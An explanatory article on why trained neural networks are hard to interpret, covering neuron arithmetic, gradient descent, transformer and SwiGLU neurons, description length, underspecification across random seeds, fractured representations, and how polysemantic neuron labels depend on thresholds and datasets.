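# Why the neurons and parameters of trained neural networks are hard to explain

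## What neurons, parameters and training objectives are

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many copies of one simple unit, the neuron. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of them. Engineers choose how the units connect, what data to use and how to score the network's outputs, but they don't choose the parameters. An automatic procedure called training adjusts those little by little to improve the scores. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers in interpretability, the field this paper surveys, try to work out what such networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs.

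### Neurons, layers and parameters

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. With three inputs:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

a = f(z)

The weights and the bias are parameters. The function f is nonlinear, meaning its graph is not a straight line, and its result a is the neuron's activation. With inputs 2, −1 and 3, weights 0.5, 1 and 0.2, and a bias of −0.1, the weighted sum z is 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The activation depends on the choice of f. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, gives 0.5. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and gives 0.62. It also has a slope everywhere, which the textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* lists as an advantage because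 learning depends on slopes. Swish multiplies z by its own sigmoid and gives 0.31. If the third input drops from 3 to 0, the sum falls to −0.1. ReLU now gives exactly 0, while Swish gives about −0.05, a small negative value that matters in current language models.

A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs, each with its own weights. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Without the nonlinearity f, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

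Parameters and activations are both long lists of numbers, but parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations are computed anew for each input. Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, has about eight billion parameters. It has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 neurons in all, according to *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, the Neuron Persona Library's online catalogue of experiments on every one of them. For every word or word fragment in a text, the model computes 442,368 new activations, one for each neuron.

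### How training changes the parameters

Training needs a loss, a formula that turns the network's outputs into a single number, lower being better. Gradient descent then changes each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L changes as the weight w changes, and η is the step size. *Neural Networks*, a University of Washington lecture, describes the method as greedy because each step goes downhill from the parameters' current values.

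The three-input neuron can illustrate one training step. If it uses ReLU, its target output is 1, and the loss is the squared error, then an output of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. The derivative for each weight is 2(a − 1) times that weight's input, where a is the neuron's output. The derivatives are −2, 1 and −3 for the weights and −1 for the bias. With a step size of 0.01, the weights move to 0.52, 0.99 and 0.23 and the bias to −0.09. The same inputs now give an output of 0.65, and the loss falls to about 0.12. In a deep network, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate the derivatives for all the parameters at once. The update rule does not take into account what a weight is for, and only changes it by an amount that slightly lowers the loss, given the current values of all the other weights.

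Language models do most of their learning on one task, predicting the next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score s, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of token i is e to the power sᵢ, divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, averaged over T predictions:

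L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

The symbol θ stands for all the parameters. Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is on the", the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the logits are 2 for "stove", 1 for "shelf" and −1 for "moon". The probabilities are then 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If the text continues with "stove", the loss is −ln 0.705, or 0.35. If it continues with "moon", the loss is 3.35. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct token, so when "stove" is correct the derivatives are −0.295, 0.259 and 0.035. Backpropagation uses these to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight that contributed to the logits, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the logit for "stove" and lower the other two. Chat models go through further training with other objectives, but the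 update mechanism stays the same.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token's position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a learned code for the token. Each layer adds to it twice:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part moves information between positions. The MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately, and interpretability researchers usually call its hidden units the neurons of a language model. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into logits. Since the layers only add to the stream, its final value equals the starting code plus every component's output. Barez and colleagues single out this additive structure as a reason why transformers lend themselves to analysis. A normalisation step rescales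 the stream before it enters each component, but for any fixed input this is well approximated by multiplying by a single number.

The neurons of most current models are more elaborate than the textbook unit. They follow a design called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and which has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. It spread because it worked better in practice; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons for its success as still poorly understood. A SwiGLU neuron has three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream: a gate vector, an up vector and an output vector. With x for the normalised stream, and a dot for the weighted sum of its entries,

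a = Swish(gate · x) × (up · x)

and the neuron adds a × (output vector) to the stream. The activation changes from token to token, but the output vector does not, so everything the neuron ever contributes lies along one line. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a steering vector being a direction that researchers add to a model's activations in order to change its behaviour. In Qwen3-8B the stream is 4,096 numbers wide, so one neuron has 12,288 weights, and the neurons together account for some 5.4 billion of the model's parameters.

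A ReLU neuron is either off or positive. The product in a SwiGLU neuron can come out strongly positive or strongly negative, and there are two routes to each sign:

| gate · x | up · x | Swish(gate · x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

The neuron adds its output vector to the stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative. Different text can cause these two effects, so researchers often count the two signs separately as the neuron's poles. Which pole is called "positive" is a convention, because reversing the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025).

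One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public, shows how much the signs of the gate and up sums can matter. Its output vector points in the direction that makes "again" a more likely next token, while its gate and up vectors both point roughly the opposite way. Because the gate and up vectors are similar, Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, expected the two sums to share a sign and the activation to be mostly positive. But when they ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text, the gate sum was positive and the up sum negative in 67.7% of cases, which made "again" less likely. In the strongest of these cases, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The cases clearly related to "again" were among the 17.34% where both sums were negative, which makes the activation positive. The strongest examples were places where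 "again" would fit, such as just after "once". The neuron also promoted "again" when both sums were positive, but the researchers found no obvious pattern in the text for those cases. A tool that kept only the largest activations of each sign would have missed the clearest part of this neuron's behaviour.

Some large models replace each MLP with a mixture of experts, which consists of many smaller MLPs (the experts) and a learned router that selects a few of them for each token. Some designs also include a shared expert that runs on every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has this design, uses about 3 billion of its roughly 35 billion parameters on each token. If the router does not select an expert for a token, the neurons in that expert contribute nothing to that token.

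Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means setting its activation to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average, and seeing how the output changes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass, and the loss rose by 2.9%. The size of such an increase depends on which components stay active, and inneratom-ai (2026) noted in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the shared expert did in this test. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later layers sometimes compensate for the missing component.

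### Four things to explain

A request to explain a network may be a request for what makes a unit respond, for what the unit contributes to the output, for how units combine into an algorithm, or for the input-output function that the whole network computes. A network small enough to hold in the head shows all of these. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

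output = h₁ − 2h₂

The neuron h₂ responds only when both inputs are 1, and its contribution is to lower the output by 2. The network's algorithm is to count the ones and then cancel the total if there are two. The function it computes is exclusive or, which is true when exactly one input is 1.

What makes a neuron in a language model respond can differ from what the neuron contributes to the output, and the first is easier to study. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages with the highest activations, and describe what the passages share. That description may have little to do with the neuron's effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when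 it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated functions, when judged by the passages, even though its effect on the output is the same in these two cases. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), descriptions based on the top-activating text were typically better than output-based ones at identifying what triggers a unit, but generally worse at capturing its effect on what the model writes.

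Knowing what a neuron contributes to the output also doesn't establish what activates it. The Neuron Persona Library added the output vector of each neuron in Qwen3-8B, one at a time, to the residual stream and asked the model "Who are you?" When the vector for neuron 271 of layer 7 was added in the positive direction, the model replied, "I am a smallpox virus." In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. These replies are evidence of what the neurons contribute, but under rather artificial conditions, because the added vector could be longer than the typical residual stream vector. They don't show whether text about smallpox ever activates neuron 271.

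Even a full list of responses and contributions would not amount to an algorithm, because an algorithm also specifies which units drive which others, and in what order. A circuit is a connected set of components that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may capture only a fraction of what produces a behaviour, and that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviours people care about often span many tokens.

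The parameters completely specify the function of the whole network, so in a sense the function is already known. But nobody has a much shorter description that still predicts what the network will do on untried inputs. Knowing the function on a limited set of inputs does not reveal the algorithm either. A second small network, with the neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and an output that adds them, also computes exclusive or, but it takes the difference between the inputs instead of counting. The two networks agree on the four possible pairs of 0s and 1s, but given the inputs 2 and 0, the counting network outputs 0 and the subtracting network outputs 2.

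## Why a simple training objective does not tell us what was learned

A loss computed on the four pairs of 0s and 1s is zero for both exclusive-or networks, so someone who had only the loss and the training data could not work out which of the two training had produced. The people who train a large network also have its weights, and yet they usually cannot explain how it does its task. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that this is what one should expect. Their argument has roughly these steps:

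1. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and the people who work with such code understand it.
2. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, which hold knowledge about many kinds of object. Most of that knowledge came from the training data.
3. The data come from a complicated world, so the knowledge may not compress into anything a person could hold in mind.
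4. Meaningful understanding has, at least so far, required a compact description.
5. The rule by which a network learns is therefore much easier to understand than the network that results.

Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The others depend on what it means to compress knowledge, and on whether understanding a network requires a compact description of the whole network.

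### How a short program can have a long result

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that became the standard training material for image recognisers in the 2010s, gives an idea of the scale. Its usual training set has 1.28 million photographs, each with a label from a list of 1,000 categories. One choice among 1,000 equally likely categories takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97, bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Together the labels carry at most

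1,280,000 × 9.97 ≈ 12.8 million bits

A 100-line program with 40 characters per line and 8 bits per character takes up 32,000 bits. The labels can supply about 400 times as many.

Both figures are rough. The program relies on software libraries many times its own length, and the photographs, which the calculation leaves out, take up more than 100 gigabytes. The weights also don't have to retain all the information in the labels. Lillicrap and Kording cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, which had not easily reduced them below about 100,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, that is 3.2 million bits, still a hundred times the length of the program, and people cannot understand the shrunken networks either.

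The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to specify it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the shortest possible description length, the Kolmogorov complexity K, as the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing and then halts. The pair "01" repeated a million times is two million digits long but has a very short description. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly has no short description, because fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by even ten bits.

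Training computes the weights from the program, the data and a random seed, which is a number that fixes the initial weights and the other random choices. So, with c for a small constant,

K(weights) ≤ K(program) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

Even if the training program is short, the shortest description of the weights can be long, because the data are long. The inequality also implies that, for someone who already has the data, "run this program on these photographs" is a complete and very short description of the weights. But that description does not explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. In their view, an explanation is a compression that helps people understand.

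### Tic-tac-toe, Go and what "compact" has to mean

Lillicrap and Kording introduce compressibility by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules cannot lose. They put the number of possible Go games at more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁸. Even counting only 800 moves with 100 reasonable options each gives 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, games. Nobody has a compact way to judge a Go position, though writers of instruction books have long tried to find one. Lillicrap and Kording suppose that the rules of good play have a "heavy tail", meaning that the rules left out of any short list still matter a good deal.

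A game can have a huge number of positions and still have a short perfect strategy, so the number of possible Go games does not show that Go lacks one. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 100 heaps of up to 999 objects each, there are 10³⁰⁰ positions. Yet the perfect strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and always leave the opponent a position in which every column has an even number of ones. The failure of the instruction books makes it reasonable to guess that Go has no such short strategy, but does not prove it.

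Strictly speaking, Go does have a short solution. A few lines of code could try every continuation to the end of the game and pick the move with the best guaranteed result, but no computer could finish running them. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, learned without human games, using only the rules and a training algorithm, both of which are short. Its weights must therefore also have a short description in Kolmogorov's sense, yet the network is large and plainly contains a great deal that its designers did not know. Finzi and colleagues take this puzzle as a reason to measure information relative to an observer with limited computing power. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure such an observer can extract from data.

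A person who reads weights is an observer of this kind, so the argument holds if "compact" means both short and usable in practice. But a network may then be hard to summarize for two different reasons. One is that it has learned many arbitrary facts. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of what adults know about balloons, such as that they are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle generates that list. The other reason is that a few facts can have consequences that take a long description to work out, as in Go. A network of this second kind might have a shorter usable description that nobody has found, whereas a list of unrelated facts can hardly be made much shorter.

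### The loss leaves behaviour on other data open

Engineers usually test a trained network on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Some of these networks may differ only trivially, since many settings of the weights compute the same function. Others behave differently on data from other sources, and the procedure has no way to select the ones that behave well there.

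Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everybody is still susceptible, the number of infections I changes at the rate

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Early case counts therefore determine the difference β − 1/D, but not β or D individually. For example, infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But under the full equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% with the first pair and under 5% with the second. The pair that gradient descent finds depends on its starting value of D. In the researchers' simulation, two versions of the model that fitted the observed data identically predicted peaks that differed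 by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in deep networks by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They compared the 50 networks on ordinary test images, digitally corrupted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
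|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The differences on pixelated images were more than 20 times as large as those on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the corrupted ones. Networks with equal accuracy also disagreed about individual images. On average, two networks gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. Part of that increase is expected, because the networks are wrong more often on ObjectNet and can be wrong in many ways. But their accuracy also varied more on ObjectNet than random errors would explain (p = 0.002), which was not true on ImageNet (p = 0.203).

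The 50 networks differed from one another even though only the seed had changed, so the data and the loss must not have fully determined what they learned. If all 50 had failed in the same way, the explanation could have been a misleading cue in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The same happened with language. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to score how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well on the standard test, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. But the correlation between their gender associations for professions and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

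These numbers come from 2020 models and can't be used to estimate how often current ones fail. Even then, more data helped. Copies of a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images disagreed much less, though two copies still differed on a quarter of the images in ObjectNet.

### The loss leaves the method open

Two networks that agree on every input can still reach their outputs by different methods. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes this directly visible using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel shows its entire behaviour as a picture, and shading each pixel by one neuron's activation shows that neuron's entire behaviour as another picture.

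One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random starting weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures are effectively identical.

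The neurons in the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the output layer, and the neurons' pictures are a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns. Changing some individual weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or closed one eye, and the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing any single weight produced meaningless distortions.

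Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what a single mechanism could, such as the two halves of a face, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models.

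Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that describing the trained network's activations along axes other than its neurons would reveal a tidy structure, such as a symmetric skull. They plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation, and they also changed the weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways. These tests reasonably address simple changes of axes, but some other way of redescribing the network might still show it to be tidy.

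The evidence from large models is much thinner. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different algorithms for the two sums. But a single adding mechanism that sometimes received bad inputs could have produced the same errors. GPT-4 did not make these errors. The researchers grant that its arithmetic may have become unified, but suggest that more training may instead have only hidden the fracture. Their skull example shows why no number of correct answers could settle which of these happened.

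It is also uncertain how far the skull example generalises, because people had selected it and a tidy network that draws it was already known to exist, which is not true of most things that networks learn. Later experiments with similar pictures suggest that gradient descent can find tidier solutions when the wiring or training procedure favours them. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the special wiring of an evolved network, reset its other weights and retrained it, and many of the resulting neurons were symmetric. They also removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. They scored the results by disturbing each remaining weight in turn and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed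 the same object. Their method scored above zero on a skull, a butterfly and an apple, while three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights scored zero on all three. The score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly when the network had more or fewer layers. The measure is crude because it relies on another model's judgement and rewards robustness, which is not quite the same as readability.

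Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, whose team includes two of Kumar's co-authors, changed the loss instead:

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error comes from a second network, which compresses each neuron's pattern of activation into two numbers and then reconstructs the pattern from them. Regular patterns can be reconstructed more accurately, so the extra term pushes gradient descent towards them, and λ sets how strongly. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly produced nearly the same picture as one trained without the extra term, but Sheppard and colleagues judged by eye that its neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. For a second task, modular division, they measured how quickly a small transformer generalised, and the best version of their method cut the number of steps needed by a factor of about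 12.

So gradient descent does not inevitably produce fracture. The butterfly example also supports the more basic point that a simple objective does not tell us what was learned, because the task loss was about equally low for the tidy network and the untidy one. The difference came from a term that scores activations as well as outputs, which most training objectives lack.

Differences in method can also matter later. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the skull result as a case in which two representations are equivalent on everything observed but disagree once somebody intervenes. Similarly, the counting and subtracting networks disagree when the input is 2 and 0, and the two skull networks disagree when somebody changes a weight.

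### Whether understanding has to be compact

The third step of Lillicrap and Kording's argument concerns a network's knowledge as a whole, and does not show that the parts are unreadable. An encyclopaedia holds far more than anyone can keep in mind, and no short text could replace it, but a reader can understand any one entry. Similarly, a network could store millions of unrelated facts, about balloons and everything else, in neurons that each had a plain meaning, and a reader could look up the facts relevant to a given output.

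Some evidence suggests that how easy neurons are to interpret depends on more than the complexity of the data. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image recogniser, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training photographs and model size, 99 to 100% were. Other researchers have challenged measurements of this sort, but if the finding holds even approximately, the complexity of the photographs cannot be why the original neurons were hard to interpret.

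When a task has a strict structure, even a network's overall method may be short. For example, researchers have worked out the algorithm some small networks use for modular addition. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces a network's learned representations with a symbolic equation and leaves its behaviour largely unchanged. Its running example is a network that reverses lists. But reversing a list, like playing tic-tac-toe, has a much stricter structure than recognising balloons, so success there is weak evidence about the rest of what a large model does.

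Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a reply to Lillicrap and Kording, reject the link between understanding and compactness. They point out that people would understand 10,000 lines of code better than a model with 1,000 weights. In their view, code is understandable because a programmer can trace a mistake through every level of the program and say what it will affect. Nobody can reliably do that for a mistake in the design of a deep network, so knowing the training code is not a way of understanding the network.

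They ask instead for a description that covers every level of the system, leaves no surprises between one level and the next, and stays true as new facts come in. Brevity matters only in choosing between descriptions that do this equally well. By this standard, people would understand neural networks when they could predict that 101 layers will perform better than 100 on some task. Hardly any science of a complicated system could meet that standard, but the objection doesn't require it. If 10,000 lines of code can be easier to follow than 1,000 weights, length alone cannot be what makes the weights hard to understand.

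Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, good enough that engineers could write an image recogniser in it directly, without training. They also allow that such understanding may be impossible, and suggest that people look for a proof, which their paper does not provide. Their argument does establish that knowing a network's training objective, however simple, is not enough to explain the trained network. The experiments with random seeds and skulls strengthen that conclusion by showing that the same task loss can lead to different behaviour and different methods.

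An explanation may still exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name Explanatory Optimism for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They argue that interpretability research can succeed only if it is true, but they do not prove the conjecture. Testing it on a particular network requires looking inside that network, and many researchers have started with single neurons.

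## When a neuron has one meaning and when it has several

Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it has one meaning and polysemantic if it has several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) defines polysemantic neurons as those that "respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs". The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers agree that it responds to both but disagree about whether the two have something in common.

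To make the definition exact, take a collection D of texts or images, write a(x) for the neuron's activation on an input x, and choose a threshold t. The inputs that count are

S = {x in D : a(x) ≥ t}

or, for the negative pole, those with a(x) ≤ −t. Then sort S into groups, so that inputs in the same group are related and inputs in different groups are not. The neuron is monosemantic if there is one group and polysemantic if there are more. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use a definition much like this one for text that activates a neuron strongly. A researcher has to choose the collection, the threshold and the rule for sorting, and the answer can change with each of them. It can also change if the researcher sorts the neuron's effects on the output instead of its inputs.

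How many meanings a neuron has can depend on how we sort the inputs that activate it. In the counting network that computes exclusive or, the first neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), activates when either input is 1. Suppose x₁ is 1 when a photograph contains a cat's face, and x₂ is 1 when it contains the front of a car. If we sort the photographs by what they contain, the neuron has two meanings. But the rest of the network uses it for one purpose, to count how many inputs are 1.

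### Strong and weak activations

Describing a neuron from the 10 or 20 passages that activate it most is partly justified. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence on later computation when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But for a neuron that runs on every token of a 10-billion-token corpus, the top 3% is 300 million activations, and 20 passages may represent them badly.

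Lowering the activation threshold tends to widen a neuron's meaning. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting these weak activations changes the neuron's meaning from one ship to an era of travel, or to several topics. In his experience, weak activations mostly add related topics and don't make a readable neuron arbitrary.

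The threshold can be a percentile or a fraction of the neuron's highest activation. A percentile takes the same share of every neuron's activations, so if a neuron responds to only one token in 10,000, its top 3% consists almost entirely of activations near zero. A cut at half the highest activation avoids this, but makes the result depend on one extreme value. Cammarata is somewhat against standardising the choice across neurons and prefers to trust each neuron's own range. That is sensible for exploring, but a researcher who sets the threshold after reading the passages could raise it until it excludes the passages that don't fit their explanation.

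Researchers can measure how much a model relies on its weaker activations. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models to find the smallest share of neurons each had to keep on every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues' ablation test. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger. Keeping 21.5% of neurons on each token means that the average neuron is kept on 21.5% of tokens, well above the 6% on which its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In these models, a description of only the extreme activations would therefore leave out a good deal of what the model uses.

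### The same neuron on different texts

The choice of texts can change a neuron's apparent meaning completely. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. BERT's last layer computes 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence, and these are commonly used to summarise the sentence. The researchers called each of these numbers a neuron, then read the sentences that gave a neuron its highest values in each collection.

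For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top question-answering passages described events on a particular date, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top excerpts from the novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was top-scoring or randomly chosen. Some of the top-scoring sets came from random directions. A random direction combines all 768 numbers with random weights, so there is no reason to expect it to have a meaning of its own.

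| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 5.05 |

On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences about similar things lie close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic, whether or not the direction means anything. Each collection occupies its own region, so different neighbours lie furthest out in each one, and the same neuron can show different patterns.

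Some neurons had a meaning that partly carried over between collections. In 27.0% of neuron-token pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the question-answering passages, the token became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent as the neuron's value rose. The trend had the same direction in both collections for 5.9% of pairs, compared with about 3.1% expected if the trends were unrelated. Most of the trends in one collection did not reappear in the other.

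These "neurons" are entries in BERT's final residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP. No nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so a meaning is less likely to line up with a single entry. The similar results for neurons and random directions may therefore not extend to MLP neurons. Descriptions of either kind of neuron still need to be tested on several kinds of text.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons that promote a particular next token may be less vulnerable because they should promote it in any context. The prompts that most activated the neurons in that study came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large dataset built from many smaller ones. But a neuron that reached its maximum activation only in, say, ordinary prose could still be misleading.

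After Tigges and Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, published their results, testingthewaters (2026) raised the issue again in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking which prompts and documents they had used. The post proposes testing the methods on gibberish, on invented sequences whose pattern the model must learn from the prompt, on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. A description that works on ordinary text could fail in all of these cases, where people most need to know what a model will do.

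### What a cat's face has in common with a car

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron a standard example in *Zoom In* (2020). They wrote that most puzzling neurons turn out to have a simple explanation, but that some, including this one, respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata has since withdrawn that reading. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now argues that the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. The Chinese press article *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (雷峰网, 2026) adds that fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels have the opposite effect.

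The original interpretation relied partly on feature visualization, in which a program alters an image step by step until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, and the program could raise the activation by adding whiskers and fur, so people who looked at the result thought of animals. Cammarata's team constrained the program to activate the neuron more as real photographs do, and they also looked at what lowers its activation most.

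The round shapes are weaker evidence of a second meaning than they may seem. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, so the opposite effect must be on the weighted sum before the ReLU. Once that sum is negative, the neuron passes the same zero to the next layer for a wheel as for a blank wall. The wheels and balls are evidence about the neuron's weights, but they don't add a second meaning to its output.

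The foxes and fireboats are better evidence, because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not have predicted them and would have to keep adding items to the list. But a description can also be too broad. "Things with edges" covers every image that activates the neuron and nearly every image that doesn't. "V shape" is better only if it also excludes some images. If it is right, two bare lines meeting at an angle should activate the neuron, and a cat seen from behind or a car with a flat front should activate it much less.

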